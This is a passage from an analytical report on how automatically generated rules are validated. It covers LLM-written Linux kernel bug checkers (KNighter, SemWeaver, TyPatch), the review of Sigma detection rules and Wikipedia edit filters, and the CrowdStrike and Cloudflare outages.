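Even so, if the error rates for the two groups of LLM labels held for all the recent reactions, the agents' new labels would make up a third of the total but contain about two-thirds of the errors. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the new labels were less accurate because the agents had only one example of each new reaction instead of up to five, and because the new reactions were more unusual and probably rarer in the models' training data.

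The two groups may therefore need different treatment. Suppose, as in the first section, that reviewing a label takes one minute and repairing a wrong one later takes ten. An unreviewed label from the existing rules then leads to an average of 0.043 × 10, or about 0.4 minutes, of repair time, so review isn't worth it. An unreviewed new label leads to 0.167 × 10, or about 1.7 minutes, so a chemist should look at it first. This assumes that the chemist would catch every mistake and that someone eventually finds the mistakes in unreviewed labels. To treat the two groups differently, a database has to record where each label came from.

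### KNighter turns a bug fix into a checker

The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code and a long public history of patches, the changes that developers make to it. A patch that fixes a bug provides two labelled examples, the buggy code before the fix and the corrected code after it. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used such patches to have an LLM write checkers, programs that search the rest of the kernel for the same kind of bug.

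One patch concerned devm_kzalloc, a function that reserves memory and returns its address. If it fails, it returns an empty address, and using that address can crash the system. A developer had forgotten to check for this, and the patch added the check. From it, the LLM wrote a checker that follows each address through the code:

- When the code calls devm_kzalloc, the checker marks the address as unchecked.
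- If the code tests whether the address is empty, the checker marks it as checked.
- If the code copies the address to another variable, the checker links the two.
- If the code uses an unchecked address, the checker gives a warning.

This checker found three new bugs. The name devm_kzalloc appears more than 7,000 times in kernel code, so asking an LLM about each case would be expensive. Writing a checker, by contrast, cost about $0.24 per patch.

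In KNighter, an LLM describes the bug, plans the checker and writes the code, and another agent fixes any compilation errors. The software then runs the checker on the code before and after the patch. If the checker fails, the process starts again, up to ten times.

Yang and colleagues counted 273 failed attempts. In 65 the code did not compile, and in one it crashed. The other 207 checkers ran normally, but 173 missed the bug and 34 still reported it after the fix. Most of the failed checkers would therefore have passed a test that only required the code to compile and run without crashing.

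### "Valid" and "plausible" checkers

A checker counts as "valid" if it gives more warnings on the code before the fix than after, and fewer than 50 after. This is looser than requiring it to flag the code before the fix but not after. For example, a checker with 12 warnings before and 11 after would pass.

A valid checker is also "plausible" if it gives few false alarms when it runs on the whole kernel. It qualifies in either of two ways:

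- It gives fewer than 20 warnings in total.
- An LLM "triage agent" looks at five of its warnings and judges at most one to be a false alarm.

Yang and colleagues took the word "plausible" from research on automatic program repair, where it describes a fix that passes all the tests but may still be wrong. A plausible checker may also be wrong, because a checker with 19 warnings qualifies even if they are all false.

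If a valid checker is not plausible, KNighter has an agent try to rewrite it to remove the false alarms that the triage agent found. KNighter accepts the new version if it no longer raises those warnings and can still tell the original buggy code from the fixed code. In one case, the checker had missed a test for an empty address because the programmer had put it inside "unlikely()", a hint that a condition is rare. The refinement agent had to make the checker recognise such tests.

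Of the 61 patches, 39 led to a valid checker. Of those checkers, 26 were plausible immediately and 11 more after refinement, but 16 of these 37 reported nothing. A checker that reports nothing does no harm and may be useful if someone repeats the mistake later, but its lack of false alarms is little evidence of its quality.

### Checking the reports by hand

The triage agent discarded the warnings from the remaining checkers that it classified as false alarms. Yang and colleagues then checked the 90 warnings left by hand and found 61 real bugs and 29 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 32%. In 18 of the 29, the checker's approach was right, but it did not track a condition, such as an earlier test of the same address.

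The 32% rate is for the checkers and the triage agent together. In a separate test of the agent's contribution, two of the researchers labelled 79 warnings from the valid checkers and found only 7 real bugs. The agent recognised all 7, but it also accepted 22 of the 72 false alarms.

The agent missed none of 7 bugs, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If it mistakes a real bug for a false alarm, nobody sees the warning, and KNighter's refinement loop may change the checker so that it ignores similar bugs in future. The acceptance test would not detect this, because it only tests whether the checker still finds the original bug.

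KNighter's checkers found 92 new bugs, which had been in the kernel for an average of 4.3 years. The strongest evidence came from kernel developers, who confirmed 77 of the bugs and fixed 57. Sixteen received a number in the public register of security flaws. The 92 bugs include 30 from an additional set of 100 patches, so they did not all come from the original 61.

A person decided what to do about each report, so a false alarm wasted some time but did not change the kernel. That makes a 32% false-alarm rate tolerable, but it would be far too high for a checker that automatically blocked developers' changes.

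### SemWeaver: testing a checker on more than one fix

In 2026, two research groups built on KNighter. Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation Feedback*, argue that a patch shows what changed but not why the change makes the code safe. In one of their examples, a loop reads each entry in a list together with the next one. On the last round there is no next entry, so the code reads past the end of the list. The fix makes the loop stop one round earlier.

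KNighter's checker looked for code that reads the next entry without a protective "if" test. The fixed code also lacks that test, so the checker flagged both versions. Yi and colleagues' system, SemWeaver, gives the LLM extra information from the analysis software, such as a map of the possible paths through the code. The LLM then wrote a checker that compares the highest entry number the loop can reach with the length of the list.

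Yi and colleagues tested both checkers on 114 small programs with variations of this bug. SemWeaver's checker was right on all of them, while the one from KNighter's refinement loop was right on 56, no better than guessing. Such variations are a useful addition to the before-and-after test, which a checker can pass by recognising one particular fix.

SemWeaver did less well on a broader test. Yi and colleagues started with 39 checkers that could not tell buggy code from fixed code, and refined them in three ways:

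| | Buggy versions flagged | Flagged the buggy version only | Warnings on fixed code | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KNighter's loop | 15 | 2 | 69 | 0.448 |
| SemWeaver | 23 | 5 | 123 | 0.575 |
| SemWeaver without the extra information | 21 | 8 | 68 | 0.575 |

SemWeaver beat KNighter's loop, but the extra information doesn't account for the gain. The version without it had the same F1 and produced more checkers that flagged only the buggy code. One checker produced 73 of the 123 warnings. Results also varied between runs. SemWeaver's largest improvement cut one checker's warnings on fixed code from 27 to 2, but neither of two repeat runs reproduced it.

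This test counts warnings regardless of what they are about. One checker got credit for flagging a buggy version, but its warning was about a different problem from the one the patch fixed. KNighter's "valid" grade also relies on counting warnings, so it could be wrong in the same way.

SemWeaver rejects any edit that loses an existing warning on the buggy code, a problem Yi and colleagues call over-pruning. The reaction classifier's 80% limit serves the same purpose, but it protects a whole set of examples. A checker built from a single patch has only one known bug to preserve.

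### TyPatch: faithful rules with many false alarms

In *TyPatch*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) think KNighter gives the LLM too hard a task. For one patch that fixed a missing check, all 20 of KNighter's plans described the bug correctly and all 20 checkers compiled, but only 2 distinguished the buggy code from the fixed code. The LLM made mistakes in the complicated code needed to follow an address from one variable to another.

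In TyPatch, the LLM writes only a short rule, and one analysis program shared by all the rules does the tracking. In the rule for the missing check, an address from devm_kzalloc starts as "maybe empty" and becomes "not empty" after a successful test. Using the address while it is still "maybe empty" counts as a bug. The software checks that the functions in the rule appear in the patch or the surrounding code and that the steps can lead to the bug state. Unlike KNighter, it doesn't run the rule on the code before and after the fix.

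Three models wrote 249 rules from 100 patches. The rules found 559 different bugs in one version of the kernel, and developers had confirmed 121 of them when the paper came out. Wang and colleagues compared each rule with its patch and judged 236 of the rules (95%) faithful.

But only 7.6% to 8.7% of the reports were real bugs, depending on the model. The unfaithful rules produced 340 reports, one of which was a real bug, so they accounted for only about 3% of the 13,027 false alarms. An expert who read the rules and approved only the faithful ones would still have let through nearly all the false alarms.

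Wang and colleagues also ran KNighter on 38 of its own patches with newer models, and compared the share of reports that were real bugs:

| Model | TyPatch | KNighter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.67% | 0.31% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 9.11% | 2.66% |

These figures are far below the 68% that Yang and colleagues found for KNighter, mainly because Wang and colleagues left out its refinement and triage steps. Most of KNighter's precision seems to come from the steps after it has produced a valid checker.

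In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025), a rule finds suspicious code and an LLM judges each case, which costs more than running a program alone. *Learning From Developers* (2026) focuses on new patches rather than bugs already in the kernel.

### What the automatic tests can catch

| Test | What it catches | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the pattern produce the product in the patent? | Wrong chemistry | The right change under the wrong name |
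| Does the pattern match other classes? | Patterns that are too broad | Mistakes in the agents' labels |
| Does the checker give fewer warnings after the fix? | Checkers that miss the bug or don't recognise the fix | Checkers that fit only this fix, or warn about something else |
| Does the checker give few false alarms on the whole kernel? | Very noisy checkers | Silent checkers, and false alarms that the triage agent accepts |
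| Are the functions and steps in the rule possible? | Invented functions and bugs that can't occur | Reasonable rules that mostly give false alarms |

The product test and the before-and-after test have an advantage over the other example-based tests because a chemist or kernel developer recorded the right answer before any LLM was involved. The LLM can misunderstand this evidence but can't change it. Tests that use the agents' labels or the triage agent's decisions can repeat an LLM's mistake, because those labels and decisions are LLM output.

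None of these tests can measure how often the finished rules are right on new cases. Three chemists provided that figure for the reaction classifier. For KNighter, it came from the researchers who checked the 90 reports and the developers who confirmed the bugs.

Reviewing reports can take a lot of work. For TyPatch, Wang and colleagues reviewed all 14,159 reports from their 100 patches, about 25 for every distinct bug they found. They had already excluded six rules with more than 2,000 reports each because there would have been too much to read.

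## Sigma and Wikipedia: rules proposed and reviewed by volunteers

Open projects can spread the work of reviewing rules among many people. Volunteers review the rules in Sigma, a public collection for flagging suspicious computer activity, and the filters Wikipedia uses to stop harmful edits. People wrote the rules in this section unless the text says otherwise.

### What a Sigma rule contains

An organisation's computers keep logs of events such as logins, commands and network connections. A Sigma rule is a short text file that describes which of these events deserve attention. Software converts the file into a search that the organisation's log system can run. The SigmaHQ group maintains the public collection of more than 3,000 rules on GitHub.

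SigmaHQ's *Rule Creation Guide*, last edited in October 2022, uses the example of "whoami", a command that displays the current user's name. Administrators usually know which account they are using, but an attacker who has just broken in may not, so the command is slightly suspicious. A rule to detect it would name the type of log to search and the text to look for. The rule's writer also lists harmless explanations for a match and chooses a level from "informational" to "critical". A critical rule should never give a false positive.

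A match with a Sigma rule usually produces an alert for a security analyst to investigate. Sigma's review process determines which alerts analysts see, but analysts still decide how to respond.

### From pull request to release

Notepad++ is a text editor with a separate program that downloads its updates. In April 2026, Sigma gained a rule called "Notepad++ Updater DNS Query to Uncommon Domains". It flags the updater when it looks up the address of a website that it doesn't normally use, which could mean that an attacker has redirected it. A new rule like this one goes through several steps:

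1. The contributor writes the rule, usually starting from a similar one, and gives it the status "experimental".
2. The contributor opens a pull request on GitHub, where others can discuss the rule.
3. Automated checks look for formatting errors. SigmaHQ runs separate checks on the file's layout and on the type of log it names. Engineers at Grafana Labs wrote another, which compares the file with Sigma's official format, and donated it to the project, as they describe in Grafana Labs' *How to validate Sigma rules with GitHub Actions for improved security monitoring* (2024).
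4. The software runs the rule on logs of normal activity, in what the project calls "goodlog" tests.
5. Several detection engineers, specialists who write such rules for a living, review it. They can send it back with questions. In SigmaHQ's *Pull requests*, a label marks proposals that are waiting for an answer from a rule's author.
6. A maintainer accepts the rule, and it goes out in the next release.

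SigmaHQ's *Release r2026-04-01* (2026) lists the Notepad++ rule among both its 57 new rules and its 23 fixed ones, because somebody had already added an exception for a domain the rule should not have flagged. Another new rule about the same updater also needed an exception before its first release.

### Testing rules on normal activity

SigmaHQ's *Goodlog Tests* run the rules on seven sets of Windows logs that record ordinary activity, so any match is probably a false positive. One set comes from Windows 7, one from Windows 10, two from Windows 11 and three from Windows Server 2022.

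Whenever somebody changes a Windows rule, the software tests all of them, along with the rules for specific threats and for "threat hunting", where analysts search for attackers who have not triggered an alert. Maintainers can therefore find false positives in old rules when they add newer logs. One update to the logs came with fixes for the rules that had wrongly matched the new logs.

The results leave out matches on a list of known false positives. This is reasonable for a useful rule that occasionally raises a false alarm, but a contributor could also get a poor rule through by adding its matches to the list. UniProt's curators can similarly exclude exceptions when they test their own rules. In Sigma, the list is a public file, so reviewers can see any addition in the pull request.

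Seven sets of logs can't represent all the software that organisations use. The fixes in the April release included exceptions for Chocolatey, a popular tool for installing Windows programs, and for SenseIR.exe, part of Microsoft's security software. At least six of the 23 fixes were to Linux rules, which Windows logs can't test.

Some harmless activity is also specific to one organisation. Both attackers and administrators use PsExec, a tool for running commands on other computers. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024) notes that an alert on PsExec is a false positive wherever administrators use it routinely. It warns that Sigma rules produce many false positives in practice and usually need adjusting for each organisation. No central test can make these adjustments, because the same event can be an attack at one company and routine maintenance at another.

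### Experimental, test and stable

Sigma's specification defines three statuses for rules in normal use. The creation guide explains when a rule moves from one to the next:

| Status | Meaning | When a rule gets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental | May be noisy or give false positives, but could find interesting events | When it is new |
| Test | Mostly stable, but may need small adjustments for each organisation | After months of use without negative feedback |
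| Stable | Suitable for production systems | After about a year without significant changes, apart from added exceptions |

Two further statuses mark rules that another rule has replaced and rules that cannot run in their current form.

In its description of the rule packages, SigmaHQ writes that all experimental rules "will eventually be promoted" to test status after a grace period. It doesn't give the length of this period there or mention another review at the end of it. Elsewhere in the description, it says that rules with the status test or stable are at least half a year old and have no reported false positives.

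A rule's status affects which users run it. SigmaHQ advises new users to start with the Core package, which contains only test and stable rules of the two highest levels. When a high-level experimental rule becomes old enough, it enters this package, which is recommended to the users with the least experience adjusting rules. SigmaHQ describes experimental rules as "pretty much untested at first" beyond the goodlog tests and expert review. How much better tested they are six months later depends on how many people have run them and what those people reported.

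Other services use the same words differently. The *Sigma Rules* documentation for VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, defines a "stable" rule as one that has been in production for a couple of months. A security team that sees "stable" on two websites could assume that both rules have a year's record.

### What silence shows

A rule may draw no complaints because it works well, because hardly anyone uses it, or because its users don't report problems. Many users who find a false positive will add an exception to their own copy. Reporting it to the project takes more time and mostly benefits other people.

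Suppose a rule gives false positives at n organisations, and each has a probability r of reporting them. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is:

P(no report) = (1 − r)^n

If 20 organisations run a faulty rule and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 organisations it falls below 1%. A lack of complaints is therefore much stronger evidence for a widely used rule than for one about a rare product. Sigma distributes its rules as files that anyone can copy, so the project can't see how many organisations run each one.

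Silence is even less informative about missed attacks. A rule that never matches anything will pass the goodlog tests and attract no complaints about false positives, and neither the statuses nor the waiting periods require it to have caught an attack. The April release contains several changes to rules that may have been missing what they were meant to find:

- A rule for deletions on GitHub looked for the action "codespaces.delete". The new version looks for "codespaces.destroy".
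- Two rules concern an invisible character that reverses the direction of text, which attackers use to disguise file names. Contributors added the actual character to both.
- Contributors corrected the capital letters in a field name in 21 rules for Okta, a login service. In log systems that distinguish capital from small letters, the old versions might never have matched.

SCYTHE, a company that sells software for simulating attacks, gives a rough idea of how common such failures are. It describes running simulated attacks against 57 detection rules, 7 of which did not work. Those 7 covered common techniques, such as stealing passwords, that the security team had assumed it could detect. The company has an interest in showing that its product is necessary, and one set of 57 rules is weak evidence about Sigma as a whole. Even so, only a test that includes an attack can find these failures.

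SpamAssassin, an email filter, promotes rules based on nightly tests. Under the criteria in Apache's *Rules Project*, about 95% of a rule's matches should be spam. The rule should also match more than 0.25% of all spam and less than 1% of legitimate mail. The 0.25% minimum excludes rules that do nothing. Developers don't have to vote before promoting a rule, because the tests provide the evidence.

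A SpamAssassin rule can also be dropped. Spammers change their wording, so a good rule usually stops being good enough after a while, which Apache's *Rule Life Cycle* treats as normal. In Sigma, by contrast, a rule's status rises as it gets older, even though attackers change their methods too.

SpamAssassin can do this because spam is plentiful and easy to collect. Real attacks are rare, and companies seldom publish logs of them, so Sigma would need simulated attacks to apply a similar standard. An easier improvement would be to record when somebody last reviewed each rule. Emerging Threats, which publishes rules for network traffic, does this with a "reviewed_at" date, described in its *New metadata tag*. The date stays blank until somebody updates or reviews the rule, so users can distinguish when a rule was written from when somebody last checked it.

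### Detection rules written by language models

Security companies already offer tools that use LLMs to write detection rules. ANY.RUN announced AI-generated Sigma rules in its *Release Notes* in December 2025. Elastic, which sells a log-search system, shows an AI agent writing a rule to detect an attack on Okta accounts. The attackers try large numbers of stolen passwords, send a user repeated login requests until the user approves one, and then give themselves extra privileges. The agent's rule counts the events at each stage separately.

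Elastic argues for using an agent because it is fast. In its example, the attacks are already under way and the company needs a rule the same day, which leaves no time for months of experimental use. These product descriptions are evidence that AI-written rules are on sale, but they don't establish how many of them work.

A rule with several stages can also fail silently. If the agent gets one field name wrong, the count for that stage stays at zero and the alert may never appear. LLMs could easily make this mistake with Okta logs if they learned from older copies of Sigma's public rules, where all 21 Okta rules use outdated capitalization in field names.

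Most of KNighter's failed kernel checkers ran normally but missed the bug. Any of these that gave no warnings would also have passed a test on harmless data. This suggests that a project reviewing an AI-written detection rule should ask for logs of the attack and of some variations on it, as well as a clean result on normal activity.

SigmaHQ's creation guide predates ChatGPT and doesn't mention AI, but it suggests that the author field can record who had the idea for a rule and who wrote it. The field could also show when an LLM wrote a rule, so the project could compare false-positive reports for AI-written and human-written rules.

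### Wikipedia's edit filters

A Sigma alert goes to an analyst, but a Wikipedia edit filter can reject an edit before anyone else has seen it. The filters check every edit as the author tries to save it, while bots and volunteers look for vandalism only after the edit has appeared.

Wikipedia's edit filter talk page describes what can happen when an edit matches. The software always records the match in a log, and the filter may also do one or more of the following:

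- Tag the edit, so that other volunteers can find it and check it.
- Warn the author, who can then change the edit or save it anyway.
- Prevent the edit. The attempted text remains visible to others only through the log.
- Remove the author's "autoconfirmed" status, which gives established accounts some extra abilities.

A small mistake in a filter could disrupt the whole encyclopedia, so only edit filter managers can change filters. Wikipedia rarely grants this permission, and editors are expected to show technical skill and very good judgement first. The English Wikipedia had 140 managers in June 2024, along with 23 helpers, who can view hidden filters but not change them.

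Managers are also supposed to use filters sparingly. *Edit Filters as part of Wikipedia's socio-technical infrastructure* lists good practices that rule out filters for trivial problems such as poor style. Under these practices, separate software handles detailed checks, and dedicated blacklists handle problems with links or page titles.

### From log-only mode to preventing edits

A manager normally starts a new filter in log-only mode. Volunteers then read the matching edits and decide which ones were harmful. Managers are also expected to announce the filter on a public noticeboard, where others can examine it and object. According to Wikipedia's edit filter page, managers must not set a new filter to prevent edits until they have tested it thoroughly and posted a notice, except in urgent cases.

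Suppose a filter matches 200 edits in log-only mode, and volunteers find that 6 of them were good. If the filter only tagged edits, somebody would spend a few minutes checking those 6. If it prevented edits and matched 50 a day at the same error rate, it would block about 550 good edits a year. Many would probably come from newcomers, who might not understand what had happened or try again. An error rate that is acceptable for tagging can therefore be too high for prevention. A warning is in between because the editor can override it.

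Log-only mode gives good evidence about false positives, since the filter runs on real edits and people can read every match. It is a less reliable guide to how much vandalism the filter will stop, because vandals have no reason to avoid a filter that does nothing. Once it begins to reject their edits, they may change a few letters and try again. The log also contains only matches, so volunteers have to look elsewhere for harmful edits that the filter missed.

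Somebody still has to judge whether the matches are correct. StreamAlert, a security tool that also has a log-only mode, can automatically promote rules so that they send alerts. StreamAlert's *Rule Promotion* describes emails that list how many alerts each rule would have produced. A team that read only these emails would know which rules were noisy, but not whether the rules had matched the right things.

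AbuseFilter, the software that runs Wikipedia's filters, has an automatic safeguard against filters that mistakenly match too many edits. By default, if somebody changed a filter within the past day and it matches more than 5% of recent edits, the software switches off the filter's most serious actions. Each wiki can set its own limits. The safeguard would quickly stop those actions if, for example, a filter accidentally matched every edit containing a common word.

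Smaller mistakes would not trigger the safeguard. On a wiki with 100,000 edits a day, a filter that wrongly blocked one edit in a thousand would reject 100 a day and stay far below the 5% limit. The safeguard also doesn't apply to filters that nobody has changed recently. If a news event made a once-suspicious phrase common, an old filter could start rejecting good edits. Volunteers would then have to notice the problem in the log or hear about it from the people affected.

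### Hidden filters

Wikipedia hides some of its edit filters because vandals can read a public filter and work out how to avoid it. According to Wikipedia's edit filter helper page, administrators and several smaller groups can see the code and logs of hidden filters. Other experienced editors who want to review a proposed hidden filter can ask for details through a mailing list.

Hiding a filter prevents most people from reviewing it, including those whose edits it stops. In 2021, editors argued about whether Wikipedia was hiding too many filters. In *Edit filter noticeboard/Archive 9*, one editor compared two filters that did essentially the same thing in different parts of the site. The public filter warned authors and tagged their edits, while the hidden one prevented the edits, so the filter with the stronger action had less public review.

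The same editor thought that Wikipedia should hide only filters aimed at specific persistent vandals. Such vandals have a motive to study the code, whereas a casual vandal probably won't read it. Another hidden filter looked for inappropriate usernames. The instructions on a page for volunteers who deal with such names included monitoring this filter, but most of the volunteers did not have permission to see it.

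Keeping a filter secret is less effective than it appears, because a determined vandal can learn a lot about it from which edits fail. Secrecy can still slow a vandal down, which may be enough for a filter aimed at one person. The case for hiding a general filter is weaker, since many more people might notice its mistakes if they could read it.

Sigma's rules are all public, so an attacker can download them and privately adjust an attack until no rule matches it. Velociraptor tells detection engineers to learn how attackers can bypass each rule. An organisation can write some rules of its own and keep them secret, but then only its staff can review them.

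### What version history adds

Both projects save every version of a rule, so anyone can see which account made a change, compare the rule before and after it, and restore an older version. Sigma's history contained nearly 17,000 commits by August 2026. Each Sigma rule also has an identifier that stays the same when its title changes, so an analyst puzzled by an alert can find the rule that triggered it and read why someone added a condition. Mungall and colleagues propose managing ChEBI's classification programs on GitHub partly for these reasons.

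The history can't show how carefully anyone read a change. An approval looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour testing the rule or ten seconds glancing at the title. Comments are better evidence, particularly if they mention a specific test or a case the author missed, but a reviewer who found nothing wrong may leave none.

Restoring an old version also fixes less in Sigma than in Wikipedia. Wikipedia runs its own filters, so a correction applies to every later edit, and volunteers can use the log to find good edits that the filter rejected. When a Sigma maintainer reverses a change, organisations that have already downloaded the rule keep the faulty version until they update. Security Onion, a product that uses Sigma, updates its rules every day. Its users would therefore get new mistakes as quickly as corrections, and without a staged release a mistake could reach all of them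 at once.

### Too many proposals and malicious ones

Sigma thanked 25 contributors to its April 2026 release. Together they probably knew about far more software than any one company's security team. This breadth is the main advantage of an open project, because someone who uses an obscure installer can propose an exception for it.

But the number of people who propose rules can grow much faster than the number who can review them. If one engineer needs 30 minutes to review a rule, the 57 new rules in that release took 28.5 hours. Ten times as many would take 285 hours, or about seven working weeks, and twice that if two engineers read each rule. LLMs make such an increase more likely because they can write a convincing rule in seconds. Projects could shift some of the review work to contributors by requiring them to supply test logs.

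Attackers can contribute rules too. The April release includes rules for several recent attacks in which criminals used popular open-source packages to spread malicious code. A malicious Sigma rule would most likely be meant to hide something, and it would be less dangerous than a malicious package because a rule describes what to search for and is not a program.

For example, an attacker could propose an exception that appears to remove a common false positive but also covers the folder where the attacker's software will run. The goodlog tests would not catch this, because an exception can only reduce the number of matches. It would also look routine to a busy reviewer, since nearly all of the 23 fixes in April made rules match less. Under the creation guide, adding an exception doesn't delay a rule's promotion to stable. To catch such a change, a reviewer has to check what else the exception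 would let through, and ideally rerun a simulated attack from the exempted folder.

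## CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: automatic updates that passed their checks and failed

A faulty Sigma rule gives false alarms or misses an attack, but the computers it protects normally keep working. On 19 July 2024, a new detection rule from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. In November 2025, a file for recognising bots took down much of the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites.

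CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the detection rule, and a database query produced Cloudflare's file, so neither failure came from a language model writing a bad rule. Both failures happened in the software that read the rule or file, before its accuracy could matter. An AI-written rule also needs software to run it, so it can fail in the same way even if it is accurate.

### CrowdStrike's two release channels

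CrowdStrike installs a program called a sensor on each customer's computer. Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can watch for malicious software and block it. An error there can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating the sensor. In one, CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on a new version of the program, then releases it to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

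Detection rules took a shorter route. An engineer filled in a template, a program called the Content Validator checked the result, and CrowdStrike sent it to customers' sensors. CrowdStrike stresses that these rules are configuration data and not code, but they determine what the code does, so a new rule can make an old program do something it has never done before. Microsoft's certification of each sensor version doesn't cover later rules, because the tests use only the rules that exist at the time.

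### The 21st field

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20.

For each field, a rule can give either a specific pattern or a wildcard, which matches anything. With a wildcard in the 21st field, the sensor never had to look at the missing value. That is why the mismatch survived every check:

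| Check | Why it found nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 12 automated test cases during development | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four rules released in March and April | All had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Content Validator on 19 July | It compared the new rules with the definition, which listed 21 fields |

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules for this template, and one had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor of named-pipe activity, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed the computer.

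The rule followed the template's definition correctly. CrowdStrike later changed the sensor to supply all 21 values, which lets a rule like this run normally. Neither CrowdStrike report gives the pattern or estimates how well it would have detected attacks, but the crash would have happened however well it worked.

Engineers created each rule by filling in a form. The form came from the same definition file that the validator used to check the rule, so the rule and the check shared a mistake, as ChEBI's training and test labels did.

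### What the clean record covered

CrowdStrike says it released the July rules because of the stress test in March, its trust in the validator and the success of the earlier rules. Adam Meyers, testifying for the company, told a congressional subcommittee that its processes had worked for a decade without such an incident (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). *ICYMI* (2024), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of the hearing, quotes him as saying that CrowdStrike released 10 to 12 of these updates every day. At that rate, it would release about 40,000 in ten years.

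But only four earlier rules had used this template, and none had a specific pattern in the 21st field, so no rule had ever used the step that failed. The record therefore contained no evidence about it, and more releases with a wildcard in that field would not have added any.

According to the root cause analysis, the mismatch had been present in customers' sensors since February, and what was new in July was a rule that depended on the missing value. Meyers, however, described the mismatch as a scenario "which had not occurred before". A list of the fields that earlier rules had tested would have revealed the gap. Such a list would be particularly useful for rules written by an LLM, which can quickly produce many combinations that engineers have never tried.

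### Withdrawal and repair

CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Meyers told the hearing that the company had sent them "to all customers in one session". Computers that were offline during that time were not affected.

Withdrawing the rules did not repair computers that had already crashed, so at first people had to fix them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

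The company then made several changes:

- The software that builds the sensor checks that the number of inputs matches the template.
- The sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it.
- The validator rejects rules that need more inputs than the sensor supplies.
- Engineers test every field with a specific pattern, and they test every new rule instead of only the first one for each template.
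- New rules go to a small group of computers first and then to successively larger groups.
- Customers have more control over when they receive new rules.

Any of the first four changes would probably have prevented the crash. Releasing the rules in stages would still have let some computers crash, but far fewer, and it also protects against mistakes that nobody has thought to test for. When a member of Congress asked what CrowdStrike had changed besides staged release and testing, Meyers replied, "That is the primary change that we've made."

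### Cloudflare's oversized file

Cloudflare's Bot Management system gives each website request a score that indicates whether it came from a person or a bot. Website owners can use the score to block bots. A machine-learning model calculates the score from about 60 features, or traits of the request, listed in a file. Software produced a new version of this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network.

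Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of 18 November to a change in database permissions. The query that produced the file listed the columns of a table without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned duplicate columns from a second database, which pushed the file past its limit of 200 features. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling the 60 features in use would give only 120, so either the list more than tripled or it already contained features that the model wasn't using.

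The limit controlled memory use, and the software correctly detected that the file exceeded it. But the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software did not handle the resulting error, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real visitors.

The main events were, in UTC:

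| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic starts to fail |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers reduce the impact by letting two services bypass the newer software |
| 13:37 | Engineers, now confident that the file is the trigger, work on restoring an older one |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing the old one |
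| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are working normally |

Cloudflare detected the problem within three minutes but took about two hours to find the cause. It was introducing the new permissions gradually, so at first only some of the database servers produced bad files. The network failed or recovered depending on which server had produced the latest file, which made the outage look like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. The gradual database change gave little protection because each bad file still went to the whole network at once.

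In its report, Cloudflare promised to check its own files as strictly as it checks files from users and to add more switches for turning off features across the network. It also planned to review how each part of its traffic software handles errors.

### An outage caused by switching rules off

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December, before it had finished this work. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers were gradually increasing how much of each request the firewall could examine, in response to a serious security flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size, so the engineers switched the tool off.

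Cloudflare's engineers used a kill switch that reaches every server within seconds. It had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software correctly skipped those rules, but a mistake that had been in the code for years made it fail when it tried to read their results.

Like CrowdStrike's release process, the kill switch had a good record that did not include the case that caused the failure. Withdrawing a rule also changes a running system, so a team should test withdrawal on every type of rule before an emergency.

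### Safeguards in working order

The two companies' remedies fit into a sequence, from checking a new file to replacing it if it fails:

1. **Input limits.** The program checks the file's size and format before using it. It also needs a safe response when a file fails the check. Cloudflare's new policy is to keep the old file if possible. Otherwise, each service either lets traffic through without the check or blocks it. Letting traffic through may admit bots, while blocking it turns away real visitors.
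2. **Tests of the program as well as the file.** Engineers load the new file into a copy of the program that will use it and run both on realistic data. CrowdStrike's validator examined only the file. The company has since also tried fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes.
3. **A small first group.** If CrowdStrike had started with 0.1% of the 8.5 million computers, about 8,500 would have crashed. The group also has to resemble the rest. The December outage affected only customers who used both Cloudflare's older traffic software and a particular set of rules, so a first group without any such customers would have shown no problem.
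4. **Automatic halt.** Software monitors the first group and stops the release if something goes wrong. Crashes are easy to detect, but the older Cloudflare software gave every request a score of zero without producing errors. A monitor that counted only error pages would have missed this. For a classifier, it should also watch for sudden changes in the share of "yes" answers.
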